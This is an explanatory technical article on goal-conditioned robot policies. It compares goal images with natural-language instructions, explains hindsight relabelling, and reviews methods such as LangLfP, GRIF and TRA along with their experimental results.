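# Goal-conditioned policies and multi-task agents: instructions, goal images and other ways of stating a goal

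## What a goal-conditioned policy is

A policy is the rule by which an agent, such as a robot or a video game character, picks its next action from what it observes. A goal-conditioned policy also takes a goal as input, so one trained agent can do many tasks and a person can switch between them by changing the goal. It is usually written π(a|s,g), the probability of each action a given the observation s and the goal g. For a robot arm, s might be the current camera picture and the joint angles, a might be a small movement of the hand, and g might be a photograph of a laid table or the sentence "put the cup next to the plate". The policy is now nearly always a neural network. It takes in s and g and outputs an action, the arm moves, and the process repeats with a new s and the same g until the task ends or someone supplies another goal.

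People can state g in many forms. An instruction is a sentence that states the goal, and a goal image is a picture of the scene as it should look at the end of the task. "Goal specification" is the general term for whatever form the policy receives. The form determines which recordings can serve as training data, limits how exactly a user can state a task, and affects the mistakes the agent makes.

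### From one policy per task to one policy

The simplest way to make a robot do ten tasks is to train ten policies of the form π(a|s) and load the one for the current task. Lynch and Sermanet (2020), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, describe single-task policies like these as the standard setup in imitation learning. But each policy needs its own demonstrations, and the others can't use what it learns about closing a gripper around a handle.

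A task number is an easy improvement. One network handles all ten tasks and receives, along with the observation, a row of ten digits with a 1 in the position of the wanted task and 0 everywhere else (a "one-hot" code). Formally this is already π(a|s,g), but with a very poor g. Any two one-hot codes are equally far apart, so the input doesn't indicate that opening a drawer is more like opening a cupboard than like wiping a table. A task that nobody numbered before training has no code, so the user cannot ask for it. A photograph or a sentence has content, which the network may be able to use to relate a new goal to goals from its training.

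The idea of a changeable goal comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, presented an algorithm for an agent whose goal keeps changing, which transferred knowledge from one goal to another. Veeriah, Oh and Singh (2018), in *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning*, credit the same paper with all-goals updating, in which the agent revises its estimates for every possible goal after each step, whichever one it was pursuing. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) points to a possible earlier origin in work by Schmidhuber and Huber from 1990 and 1991 on selective attention, where extra input patterns encoded which task the system should do next. That work did not include the reuse of past experience under a different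 goal, which later methods took from Kaelbling.

A value function V(s) estimates how much reward an agent can expect from state s onwards. Early research mostly stayed with problems small enough for a table to list every state and goal. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced the table with a single function V(s,g;θ), with adjustable parameters θ, trained over states and goals together. An older architecture called Horde had kept a separate value function for each goal.

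Schaul and colleagues tested both task numbers and goals with content in small grid mazes. With one-hot codes, which only number the goals, the method could estimate values for new pairings of a state and a goal, but only if each had appeared in training. When they drew the goals as pixel grids and trained on half of them, the function also gave useful values for the other half. After training on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, it could even guide an agent to goals in the fourth. This relied on describing states and goals with the same features, so that what the network had learned about states in the fourth room carried over to goals there.

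Rewards remained a difficulty because an untrained agent that is rewarded only for reaching its goal hardly ever earns a reward, and so has nothing to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by storing each episode with the goal the agent was pursuing, then storing it again with a goal the episode did reach and recomputing the rewards to match. The paper gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right but would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Substituting the goal afterwards is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent takes but not how the world responds to them.

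A toy problem shows how much the hindsight copies help. The agent sees a string of n bits, flips one bit with each action, and loses a point at every step until the string matches a target. A standard deep Q-network (a neural network that estimates the value of each action) solved the problem only up to n = 13. With hindsight copies in its training data, the same kind of network solved it up to n = 50, where the string has about 10¹⁵ possible states.

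Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, call this technique the "ubiquitous" method of relabelling when the reward is a plain yes or no. They then return to Kaelbling's more ambitious version, which updates on every goal. This normally takes computing time in proportion to the number of goals, but their network outputs its estimates for all goals in one pass. In a computer game with 512 goals, it ran only 34 per cent slower than a network that learned about one goal at a time.

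### Training by imitation

Trial and error is slow on a physical robot, and many goal-conditioned policies learn from recordings of people operating the machine. In behavioural cloning the policy learns to predict the actions in those recordings. A recording, or trajectory, is a sequence of states and actions τ = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, …, s_T). Each one comes with a goal g, and training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the following sum as large as possible:

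J(θ) = Σ_(τ,g) Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | s_t, g)

The outer sum runs over the recordings and the inner one over the steps of each recording. Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to the action the person took. A probability of 0.9 contributes −0.11 and a probability of 0.1 contributes −2.3, so the recorded actions that the policy rated least likely lower the total most. The objective contains no reward, so nobody has to write a program that recognises success. For continuous actions, Ding, Phielipp and colleagues (2019), in *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning*, minimise the squared distance between the predicted action and the recorded one. This is equivalent to maximising the sum if the policy's output is a bell curve of fixed width centred on its prediction.

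To see what g contributes, suppose that all recordings start with the hand above the middle of the table, and that half of them move left to a cup and half move right to a plate. A policy π(a|s) can do no better than give each direction a probability of one half. If it minimises squared distance it does worse still: it learns the average of left and right, which is to stay put. Once the network also receives g, it can put nearly all its probability on left when the goal is the cup and on right when it is the plate. (Nothing in the formula forces it to use g, and where the observation alone predicts the action, a policy can score well while disregarding the goal.)

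### Goals added in hindsight

The sum needs a goal for every recording. A person who operates a robot freely, with no assigned tasks, produces recordings that have none; researchers call these play data. Hindsight relabelling fills the gap by treating a state that the trajectory did reach as the goal it was pursuing. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, adapted the idea from reinforcement learning to behavioural cloning, and the procedure is short:

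1. Take a recorded trajectory and pick any moment t in it, with its state s_t and its action a_t.
2. Pick any later moment t′ in the same trajectory and look up the state s_t′.
3. Declare that later state to be the goal, g = s_t′.
4. Add (s_t, a_t, g) to the training data as an example of what to do in s_t in order to reach g, and repeat for other pairs of moments.

If the states are camera pictures, every g produced in this way is a goal image that cost nobody any labelling effort.

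A short unlabelled recording yields many pairs of a state and a later goal. A recording of 50 steps has 50 actions and 51 states. The first state has 50 later states that can serve as its goal, the next has 49, and so on down to 1, which makes 50 × 51 / 2 = 1,275 pairs. Ghosh and colleagues give the general count as "T choose 2" for a trajectory of T states. A recording of 100 steps gives 5,050 pairs, about four times as many.

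The number of pairs somewhat overstates the amount of data, because all 1,275 pairs share the same 50 recorded actions. Nearby goals are also more common than distant ones, and just over half of the pairs have a goal at most 15 steps ahead. Which pairs to use is therefore a design decision. Lynch and Sermanet, for instance, cut their play data into windows of one to two seconds and took the goal image from within the window.

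A relabelled example shows a way of reaching the goal, but it may be a poor one. Ding and colleagues say that relabelling a demonstration with the states along it assumes the demonstrator took the fastest route from each state to every later one. A person at play who waves a hand about before picking up a cup breaks that assumption, and the policy learns the waving along with the picking up. Ghosh and colleagues avoid the problem by counting the agent as successful if it is at the goal when time runs out, whatever route it took. They also give the policy the number of remaining steps as an input.

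In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) showed that a policy cloned from relabelled data converges to one that picks each action with a probability proportional to how often the data contain that action in that state, multiplied by how likely the action was to lead to the goal. An action that reached the goal by luck therefore still gets some probability.

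An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose throw A lands a ball in the bin 90 per cent of the time, while throw B, which is meant for a different target, lands it there 30 per cent of the time. An agent that always uses A when the goal is the bin succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Its throws at both targets, half A and half B, are then pooled and relabelled by where the ball ended up. Among the throws that ended in the bin, three quarters are A and one quarter are B. A policy cloned from this data uses the same mix when the goal is the bin, so its success rate drops to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 75 per cent.

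In Eysenbach and colleagues' example, which has two tasks and a single state, the return falls by about 13 per cent. They also prove that repeated rounds of collecting, relabelling and cloning can make a policy worse each time. A bigger network or dataset doesn't fix this, because the damage comes from pooling the actions of different tasks. The result is consistent with Ghosh and colleagues' proof that relabelled cloning finds the best policy, because that proof assumes an environment without randomness and data that include every possible behaviour. The harm arises only when tasks call for different actions in the same situation, and random outcomes make it more likely. The loss is probably modest with recordings of competent people handling objects, since their movements mostly do what they intended. It is more of a concern for an agent that learns from its own clumsy attempts. One common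 compromise, which *GCHR* (2025) takes as its starting point, keeps reinforcement learning and adds the relabelled cloning objective as an extra term.

None of this produces instructions. A later state in a recording can serve directly as a goal image, but an instruction requires a description of what happened, which the recording alone doesn't provide. Lynch and Sermanet showed people short clips of the robot and asked them what instruction they would give to get from the first frame to the last. A captioning model, which writes descriptions of pictures or video, can do this instead, but it will make errors of its own. Sometimes a simple rule is enough, provided that a program knows or can estimate where the objects are. Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022), in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, attach the words "on the left of" whenever one object's horizontal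 coordinate is smaller than the other's.

So the 50-step recording gives 1,275 pairs with goal images, without any labelling. With instructions, it gives no examples until someone writes a sentence describing it, and then it gives 50, one for each action. Few of the 1,275 pairs would be worth describing anyway, since people have no ready phrase for a goal such as the hand being four millimetres further to the left.

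### What a goal fixes and what it leaves open

Andrychowicz and colleagues treat a goal g as a test, f_g, that every state either passes or fails; the agent may finish in any state with f_g(s) = 1. *A tale of two goals* (2025) writes S_g for the set of all states in which the agent has achieved g. A goal in this sense is a set of acceptable outcomes, and a specification picks out that set. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes goals as constraints. A goal image is a very strict constraint that singles out one state, while a phrase such as "find a red object or a wooden one" allows many. Goal images are easy to make from recordings, but they specify more than most users intend.

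We can measure the difference in a small example, where a cup, a plate and a spoon are in three different cells of a row of ten on a table. The objects can be arranged in 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways. We can measure how much a specification narrows down the arrangements in bits, since each bit halves the number that remain. A specification that allows n of the 720 arrangements fixes log₂(720/n) bits.

| Goal specification | Arrangements that satisfy it | Bits fixed |
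|---|---|---|
| "Cup left of plate" | 360 | 1.0 |
| "Cup next to plate" | 144 | 2.3 |
| "Cup immediately left of plate" | 72 | 3.3 |
| "Cup in cell 3, plate in cell 4" | 8 | 6.5 |
| Goal image | 1 | 9.5 |

"Cup left of plate" allows half of all arrangements, because each arrangement can be paired with the one where the cup and plate are swapped. "Cup immediately left of plate" allows 72, because the cup and plate can occupy nine pairs of neighbouring cells and the spoon can lie in any of the eight remaining cells. The goal image allows only one arrangement.

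Suppose a user wants the cup immediately left of the plate and does not care where the spoon is. The user arranges the table, photographs it with the spoon in cell 2, and gives the robot the photograph a day later, when the spoon is in cell 9. If the robot follows the photograph strictly, it must also move the spoon back to cell 2. Of the photograph's 9.5 bits, 3.3 specify what the user wants. The other 6.2 record incidental details, namely which pair of neighbouring cells the cup and plate occupied and where the spoon was. This is an overspecified goal, one that fixes details the user does not care about. Goal images do this because they fix the position of everything in view, including the robot's own arm.

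A sentence that doesn't mention the spoon lets the policy put it anywhere, which is useful unless the user cares where it ends up. If the spoon is already where a guest will want it, "cup immediately left of plate" still counts all eight spoon positions as success, so a robot that sweeps the spoon along the table on its way to the plate has met the goal. Such a goal is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open something the user cares about. "Cup next to plate" is also underspecified if the user wants the cup on the left, since half of the 144 arrangements it allows have the cup on the right. People fill such gaps with a shared assumption that anything nobody mentions should stay where it is. A cloned policy acts on that assumption only as far as the people in its training data did.

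In *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) point out that instructions and tasks do not correspond one to one. "Pick up the marker" can mean the blue marker or the green one, and a person can ask for the blue marker in several different ways.

Sometimes the user wants precision and cares where every object goes. Matching one photograph would then take a long sentence full of cell numbers. On a real table, which has no cells and where objects can also turn, writing a sentence that precise would be impractical.

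The table also idealises both forms. It gives "left of" an exact definition, but in behavioural cloning nobody writes down the set S_g, and the policy infers its boundaries from which recordings were paired with which words. Similarly, a network does not need every pixel to match a goal image. It tolerates some differences and not others, and the user may not know which. Mahmoudieh and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to go to a chair next to a tall flowering plant. If the goal image shows a red chair and a yellow flower, the robot may not go to a blue chair beside a red flower, so to be safe the user might have to supply a collection of images that covers the variation.

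### Goals that no single image can express

A single image can't express some goals, such as those that allow a choice. On a desk with several markers, "grasp any marker" has as many successful outcomes as there are markers, and Nair and colleagues note that one goal image could capture only one of these outcomes. An image of the hand holding the green marker doesn't show that the blue one would have done just as well.

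Other goals have no final state. Nair and colleagues give the example of moving to the right indefinitely. A goal image can't express this, because any picture of the robot further to the right also sets a place to stop. Their method uses a classifier that takes the starting image, the current image and the instruction, and estimates whether the change between the images fulfils the instruction. Because the classifier measures "right" from wherever the robot started, a planner can apply it again from each new position to keep the robot moving.

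Manner and speed are harder to specify. A closed drawer looks the same whether someone closed it slowly or slammed it, so a picture of it cannot specify the gentle version. S_g cannot either, because it is a set of end states and the difference lies in the path. Colas and colleagues use a fuller definition, which allows a goal to constrain several consecutive states as well as a single one. A sentence can state such a goal with one adverb, but a system that accepts the sentence will not necessarily act on the adverb. Nair and colleagues concede that their method cannot capture "close the drawer slowly", since its classifier compares two moments and gets no information about what happened between them.

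Instructions and goal images are the two most common ways to specify a goal, but there are several others. A sketch is a quick line drawing of the desired scene that keeps the rough layout of a goal image but leaves out colour, texture and fine detail. A video shows how to do the task as well as how it should end. *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) says that videos convey motion and how it unfolds over time, while still images convey how objects are arranged. A goal can also be given as coordinates, such as a point in a maze or the place where a box should stand, usually with a margin of error within which the goal counts as reached.

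## Training on goal images, commanding in words: LangLfP and GRIF

Hindsight relabelling supplies huge numbers of goal images, but they are an awkward way to command a robot. A user who wants the drawer open would need a photograph of the same desk with the drawer already open. Typing "open the drawer" is easier, but each instruction in the training data takes someone time to write. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) still describes language labels as expensive and often less diverse than the recordings they describe.

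LangLfP and GRIF train mostly on goal images and take instructions once the robot is in use. In both, one encoder turns a goal image into a vector and another turns an instruction into a vector of the same length. The policy receives the goal only as one of these vectors, called the task embedding z, so it is written π(a|s,z). If "open the drawer" and a picture of the open drawer produce similar vectors, the policy can use what it learned from such pictures to follow the instruction. It is hard to make the vectors similar when few recordings come with a sentence.

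### Learning from play

Lynch and Sermanet built LangLfP ("language conditioned learning from play") on learning from play (LfP), which trains a policy to imitate play data, with goals given only as images. Play is quick to collect because nobody has to reset the scene or divide the recording into tasks. *CALVIN* (2021), a later benchmark based on 24 hours of play, points out that play also includes fumbles and second attempts, from which a policy can learn to retry. But some tasks come up rarely in play, especially those that are possible only after another task.

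The play data in LangLfP comes from people operating a robot arm for about seven hours at a simulated desk with a sliding door, a drawer, three buttons and one loose block. The recording gave some 10 million overlapping windows of one to two seconds, each with its last frame as the goal image. Annotators wrote instructions for 10,000 randomly chosen windows, including "open the drawer", "slightly close your hand" and "do nothing".

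Play data contains many ways to reach the same result. A hand can approach a handle from the left or from above, and a policy that averaged the two might miss it. LangLfP therefore also gives the policy a latent plan, a vector that represents one way of getting from the start of the window to the goal. During training, one network infers the plan from the whole window, and a second learns to predict likely plans from only the first state and the goal. When the robot is in use, the future is unknown, so the policy follows a plan drawn from the second network's prediction.

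### One policy, two encoders

Multicontext imitation learning, the training method behind LangLfP, accepts any number of kinds of goal. Each kind has its own dataset and its own encoder, and they all share one policy. With goal images and instructions, a training step goes as follows:

1. Draw one batch of windows with goal images and another with instructions.
2. Encode the images with the image encoder and the instructions with the text encoder. Each encoder outputs a task embedding z of 32 numbers.
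3. Give z and the observations to the policy, and compute the log-probability of the recorded actions.
4. Average the results for the two batches, and adjust the policy and both encoders to raise that average.

For K kinds of goal, training maximises

J(θ) = (1/K) Σ_k E_((τ,c)∼D_k) [ Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | s_t, f_k(c)) ]

where D_k is the dataset for the k-th kind of goal, c is a goal specification from it and f_k is the matching encoder. This is the behavioural cloning objective from before, averaged over kinds of goal. (The latent plan adds a further term, which trains the second network to agree with the first.)

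The averaging gives the labelled windows far more weight than their share of the data. About a thousand windows have a goal image for each one that has an instruction, but the two kinds count equally at every step. If the batches are the same size, training uses each labelled window about a thousand times as often as each unlabelled one.

LangLfP's training objective doesn't directly compare images with sentences. It aligns the two encoders only indirectly, because both feed the same policy, which can use its capacity better if "open the drawer" and the picture of the open drawer are encoded as similar vectors. But the policy could also learn to handle two separate sets of vectors. GRIF instead explicitly trains the encoders to align.

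### Results on the simulated desk

The main test had 18 tasks, such as opening the drawer or pressing the green button. Another test combined these tasks into 925 different chains of four. The agent received a new goal after each success and had eight seconds for each task. All the methods below used the same network architecture and received camera images.

| Method | Training data | Goal at test time | 18 tasks | Four-step chains |
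|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangBC | 1.5 hours of labelled task demonstrations | Text | 20.0% | 7.1% |
| Restricted LangLfP | 1.5 hours of play, plus labels | Text | 47.1% | 25.0% |
| LfP | 7 hours of play | Goal image | 66.4% | 53.0% |
| LangLfP | 7 hours of play, plus labels | Text | 68.6% | 52.1% |
| TransferLangLfP | As LangLfP, with a pretrained language encoder | Text | 74.1% | 61.8% |

The chain scores are the share of steps completed, and an episode ends at the first failure. LangLfP's score of 52.1 per cent therefore means that it completed about 2.1 of the four steps on average, not that it finished half of the chains.

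The comparison between LfP and LangLfP is well controlled, since both learned from the same seven hours of play. Their scores are equal within the margin of error, so words worked as well as goal images on this desk. But the two policies were trained separately, so the result doesn't show that a single policy follows both equally well.

The comparison with LangBC, the text-only baseline, is harder to interpret. LangBC learned from 100 demonstrations of each task, 1,800 in all, and scored 48.6 points below LangLfP on the 18 tasks, but that gap has several causes. The restricted version of LangLfP removes one of them, the difference in the amount of data, by cutting the play to 1.5 hours, the same length as the demonstrations. It still beats LangBC by 27 points. The two still differ in the kind of behaviour recorded, in the labels and in whether the policy also trained on goal images. No version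 trained on labelled play alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the goal images.

In another set of runs, the network received the exact positions of the objects instead of camera pictures. The restricted version scored 88.0 per cent on the 18 tasks and the full one 88.5. It seems that an hour and a half of play was enough to learn how to move, and that the other five and a half hours mainly helped the network interpret pictures.

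The arm's starting position also affected the results. Earlier tests of LfP started each episode from the first frame of a demonstration. In a drawer task, the arm could already be near the drawer, so a policy could infer the task without using the goal. Lynch and Sermanet instead started every episode from the same neutral pose. LangBC, which had done well on its first instruction before this change, did much worse after it, while LangLfP did only slightly worse.

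LangLfP's text encoder learns its vocabulary from the 10,000 labels and averages the vectors for word pieces, which discards word order. TransferLangLfP instead starts from sentence vectors produced by a frozen, pretrained multilingual language model. Lynch and Sermanet tested both with 14,609 instructions containing synonyms absent from training, such as "brick" for "block". TransferLangLfP succeeded 60.2 per cent of the time and LangLfP 37.6 per cent. With instructions translated into 16 other languages, the figures were 56.0 and 27.9 per cent. The tasks were the same 18 throughout, so the gain is in understanding wording, not in the range of things the robot can do.

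The 27.9 per cent is also a reason to interpret the success rates cautiously. LangLfP had no training in those languages, and Lynch and Sermanet attribute its successes to common play movements that happened to complete the task. On a small desk with few things to do, a policy that can't understand the instruction still succeeds more than a quarter of the time. LangBC scored less than that with instructions in English. The main test was also fairly easy for the text encoder, because 74.3 per cent of its instructions appeared somewhere in the training labels.

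Words had a practical advantage that the scores don't measure. In one run the gripper got stuck against the sliding door on its way to the red button. The operator typed an instruction to move back, then one to open the door further, and then repeated the original request. Making a goal image for each correction would have been slow.

### How few labels LangLfP needed

LangLfP needed labels for only 0.1 per cent of its windows because the policy learned to grasp, pull and push from goal images. The labels mainly had to connect phrases to behaviour it was already learning. When the network received exact object positions, doubling the labels from 5,000 to 10,000 made little difference. With camera pictures, performance was still rising at 10,000, which suggests that most of the labels are needed to link words to what the camera shows.

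The percentage makes the saving look larger than it was because it is a share of overlapping windows. Laid end to end, 10,000 clips of one to two seconds would last 2.8 to 5.6 hours, and the whole recording lasted seven hours. Even allowing for overlap between the clips, the annotators probably watched a third of the play or more. That share would become small only if the recordings grew much faster than the number of labels.

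### GRIF matches instructions to changes

In *Goal Representations for Instruction Following*, Myers, He and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to a real robot arm and explicitly trained the two encoders to agree. An instruction such as "move the metal pan to the left" describes a change. A photograph of the finished scene shows a pan, a towel and a microwave, but it doesn't show that the pan moved or that it used to be further to the right. Their system, GRIF, therefore encodes the start image s_0 and the goal image g together as h(s_0,g), rather than the goal image alone, and trains this vector to match the encoded instruction f(ℓ).

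The training method is contrastive learning, which raises the similarity of matching pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

C(s,g,ℓ) = cos(f(ℓ), h(s,g))

A labelled trajectory supplies a matching start image, goal image and instruction, marked +. Other trajectories supply k mismatched image pairs and k mismatched instructions, marked −. The loss has two parts:

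L_lang→goal = −log [ exp(C(s⁺,g⁺,ℓ⁺)/β) / ( exp(C(s⁺,g⁺,ℓ⁺)/β) + Σ_i exp(C(s_i⁻,g_i⁻,ℓ⁺)/β) ) ]

L_goal→lang = −log [ exp(C(s⁺,g⁺,ℓ⁺)/β) / ( exp(C(s⁺,g⁺,ℓ⁺)/β) + Σ_j exp(C(s⁺,g⁺,ℓ_j⁻)/β) ) ]

L_task = L_lang→goal + L_goal→lang

Each fraction is the probability of picking the right match out of k + 1 candidates. In the first part, the candidates are changes that might match a given instruction, and in the second, they are instructions that might match a given change. The temperature β sets how sharply the probabilities respond to differences in similarity.

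In an invented example, β = 0.1, k = 2 and the instruction is "put the spoon on the towel". The instruction's similarity is 0.8 to the correct change, 0.6 to a change in which the spoon goes into the pot, and 0.1 to one in which the towel moves left. Dividing by β and exponentiating gives about 2,981, 403 and 3. The correct change gets 2,981 / 3,387, or 88 per cent, of the probability, and the first part of the loss is −log 0.88 ≈ 0.13.

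In the other direction, suppose the correct change has a similarity of 0.7 to the sentence "put the spoon in the pot" and 0.2 to "move the towel to the left". The correct sentence gets 73 per cent, which adds 0.32 and makes the total loss about 0.44. Encoders that could not tell the candidates apart would give each a third, for a total of 2.20. Most of the remaining loss comes from the sentence about the pot, so training makes its largest correction there. If that sentence's similarity fell to 0.3, the second part of the loss would drop to about 0.01.

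The mismatched examples have to be difficult for the encoders to learn anything useful. If they all came from other kitchens, the encoders could find the right match just by checking which objects are present. Myers and colleagues filled half of each batch of 256 with trajectories in the order they were stored, which put many from the same scene together. The encoders then had to distinguish between tasks that used the same spoon and towel.

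### Adapting CLIP to two pictures

A few thousand labels can't cover every household object, so GRIF starts from CLIP, a pair of image and text encoders that learned to match pictures with captions from the internet. CLIP takes one picture, and GRIF needs to give it two. If W is the set of weights in CLIP's first layer, GRIF stacks the two pictures and uses [W/2; W/2] as the new first layer. Its output is

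½(W s_0 + W g)

Halving the weights keeps the output in the range that the later layers were trained on. If the two pictures are identical, the output is exactly what CLIP would produce for one of them.

Swapping s_0 and g, however, leaves this sum unchanged, so at the start of training the modified encoder can't distinguish putting a spoon on a towel from taking it off. The two halves of the first layer must diverge during contrastive training on the labelled trajectories. The encoder therefore learns the direction of a change, as well as vocabulary, from the labels.

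After this stage, GRIF freezes both encoders and trains the policy by behavioural cloning. Labelled trajectories give examples with z = f(ℓ), and all trajectories give examples with z = h(s_0,g). For an unlabelled trajectory, the goal image is the final frame half the time and a random earlier frame otherwise.

### GRIF on a real robot

The dataset held about 54,000 trajectories from 24 kitchen and tabletop environments, 7,000 with instructions and 47,000 without. A scripted program collected around 10,000 of the 54,000, and people collected the rest. The labelled share was 13 per cent of trajectories, compared with 0.1 per cent of windows in LangLfP, but a complete trajectory is much longer than a window. GPT-3.5 wrote five paraphrases of each instruction, and every method in the comparison used them.

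Myers and colleagues tested 15 instructions that were not in the training data. Scenes A and B each had several loose objects, and scene C had only one, a towel. Each instruction got ten attempts in scenes A and B and five in scene C. A person judged the results, and moving a wrong object counted as a failure. Averaging the published scores for each task gives the following.

| Method | Scene A (8 tasks) | Scene B (3 tasks) | Scene C (4 tasks) | All 15 |
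|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIF | 74% | 87% | 90% | 81% |
| Adapted BC-Z | 34% | 33% | 75% | 45% |
| LangLfP-style training | 19% | 27% | 55% | 30% |
| R3M features | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LCBC | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The LangLfP-style baseline trained one policy on both kinds of goal, without CLIP or the contrastive loss. When it failed, it had often misinterpreted the instruction, so the robot reached for the wrong object or put the right one in the wrong place. The results in Scene C fit this explanation. A towel was the only object to pick up, and the baseline always succeeded at moving it to the left or to the front but never at putting it "next to the cans". Another baseline was adapted from BC-Z, an earlier robot system that took instructions or videos of people. Its training rewarded similarity between matching images and sentences but included no mismatched examples to push apart.

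LCBC learned only from the labelled trajectories and only from text. It completed tasks that were common in training, but none of the 15 new ones. A version of GRIF without the unlabelled trajectories averaged 48 per cent in scene A, which contradicts Myers and colleagues' conclusion that policies must use unlabelled trajectories to get above zero on new instructions. LCBC's score of zero must therefore have other causes, such as the lack of CLIP or of any training on goal images. The R3M baseline had the unlabelled trajectories and also scored zero, so they are not sufficient either. It probably failed because its pretrained image features stayed frozen and could not adapt to match the sentences.

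Myers and colleagues also removed parts of GRIF one at a time. The scene A averages are:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| GRIF, encoders frozen | 74% |
| GRIF, encoders and policy trained together | 71% |
| Without unlabelled trajectories | 48% |
| Without the start image | 41% |
| Without the contrastive loss | 41% |
| Without CLIP | 8% |

CLIP matters most on these figures. The version of GRIF without CLIP kept the contrastive loss but still did worse than the LangLfP-style baseline, which had neither. GRIF's large lead over LangLfP-style training therefore does not show that explicit matching is enough by itself. Seven thousand labels were probably too few to learn from scratch how words relate to objects.

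Myers and colleagues report the effect of removing the start image inconsistently. They write that the version without it failed almost completely, but in their scores for each task that version averages 41 per cent, and the one that nearly failed is the version without CLIP. By either account, removing the start image hurt performance. In a separate test without a robot, the full encoders were also much better at finding the pair of images that matched an instruction than encoders that received only the goal image.

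In that test, the full encoders placed the correct pair among their top five out of 256 candidates 86 per cent of the time, against 2 per cent by chance. That fell to 73 per cent with 3,000 labels instead of 7,000, and to 52 per cent with 1,000. Without the unlabelled trajectories, the robot mostly understood the instruction but handled the objects badly. As in LangLfP, the labels and the unlabelled trajectories contributed different skills.

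Like the classifier of Nair and colleagues, GRIF compares two moments, so it is also poorly suited to instructions about how to do a task, such as Myers and colleagues' example "pour the water slowly". GRIF's policy can learn from the actions in labelled recordings of slow pouring, but the contrastive stage does not train the text encoder to represent "slowly".

### Matching whole recordings

One response is to match the instruction to everything that happened in between. Mees, Hermann and Burgard (2022), in *What Matters in Language Conditioned Robotic Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, had already done this with HULC, which builds on multicontext imitation learning and adds a contrastive loss between an instruction and a sequence of camera images. They argue that an instruction's meaning may become visible only after several steps of movement.

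HULC was tested on CALVIN, where only about 1 per cent of the play has labels and the desk has several coloured blocks. Many of the instructions differ only in one colour word. LangLfP's instructions also used colour words, to distinguish its red, green and blue buttons, but those buttons stay in fixed places, and its desk had only one block. Mees and colleagues report that the original method mostly solved tasks with fixed parts, such as buttons, and failed to generalise to the blocks. They attribute this partly to how it represented the arm's movements, which HULC also changes.

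Reuss, Yağmurlu and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Diffusion Transformer*, compare the embeddings later, after their network, MDT, has combined the goal with the current observation. A contrastive loss matches the combined embedding for a goal image with the one for an instruction. A second extra loss trains the network to fill in missing parts of an image from a few steps ahead. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, with labels on only 2 per cent of the demonstrations, the two losses together raised the average success rate from 68.5 to 74.3 per cent. The contrastive loss contributed more. Neither loss helped on the long tasks, where a single sentence covers several steps.

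Reuss and colleagues also tested MDT in a real toy kitchen, after training it on 4.5 hours of play with 360 labels. They gave it chains of tasks and moved to the next task only when it had completed the previous one. It completed 1.56 tasks on average with instructions and 0.56 with goal images. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 16 runs of each kind. Still, it is surprising that goal images did worse, since MDT had far more training examples with them. Part of the reason may be that the goal images overspecified the tasks.

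Pre-training on videos of people can also help with a shortage of labels, as an alternative to using goal images from unlabelled play. *Unleashing Large-Scale Video Generative Pre-training for Visual Robot Manipulation* (2023) first trained a policy on a large collection of first-person videos of people handling objects, without using the unlabelled 99 per cent of CALVIN. The policy outperformed HULC, which had used all of the play data. The labelled part of CALVIN still contains about 20,000 trajectories, according to *DreamFormer* (2026).

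### Adding time to the embedding

GRIF's embeddings don't encode which tasks are steps toward others. Suppose one recording shows a robot opening a drawer, and another shows it taking a mushroom out of a drawer that is already open. No recording starts with a closed drawer and ends with the mushroom on the table, so the policy was never trained on that pairing of state and goal, although it was trained on both steps.

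*Temporal Representation Alignment* (TRA; Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) adds a contrastive loss that treats a state and a later state from the same trajectory as a matching pair. The drawer is open before the mushroom is on the table, so training moves the embeddings of these two goals closer together. When the drawer is closed and the user asks for the mushroom, the policy receives a vector close to the one for "drawer open", which it has learned to respond to by opening the drawer. The two embeddings must still differ somewhat, or the robot would have no signal to continue once the drawer was open.

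They tested TRA on the same type of robot arm as GRIF, with 13 tasks in four groups. TRA made no significant difference on one-step tasks. On tasks that repeat a similar action, such as putting several spoons on towels, it succeeded 88.9 per cent of the time with instructions, compared with 30 per cent for the best other method. On tasks that involved collecting various food items, the figures were 83.3 and 43.3 per cent, and where one step depended on another, they were 60 and 33.3 per cent. TRA used no planner and did not divide the tasks into steps.

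The same policy did worse with goal images on the last two groups, at 60 and 43.3 per cent, so MDT's kitchen result is not an isolated case. One might expect the opposite from the amount of training data, but individual tasks had margins of error of 10 to 20 points.

TRA is less informative about GRIF itself. Its GRIF baseline is TRA without the time-based loss, and in the published equations the baseline's image encoder takes only the goal image. The missing start image, which GRIF was designed around, may partly explain why the baseline scored zero on all the food-collecting tasks. The dataset also had more instructions than trajectories, so the experiment did not test learning from few labels.

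Myers and colleagues prove a limit on how much the policy's error grows on longer tasks, but the limit is loose, so the evidence for TRA comes from the experiments. For tasks twice as long as those in training, the limit allows an extra squared error of 0.25 in each dimension of the action. Actions range from 0 to 1, so a policy that always output 0.5 would never have a squared error above 0.25.

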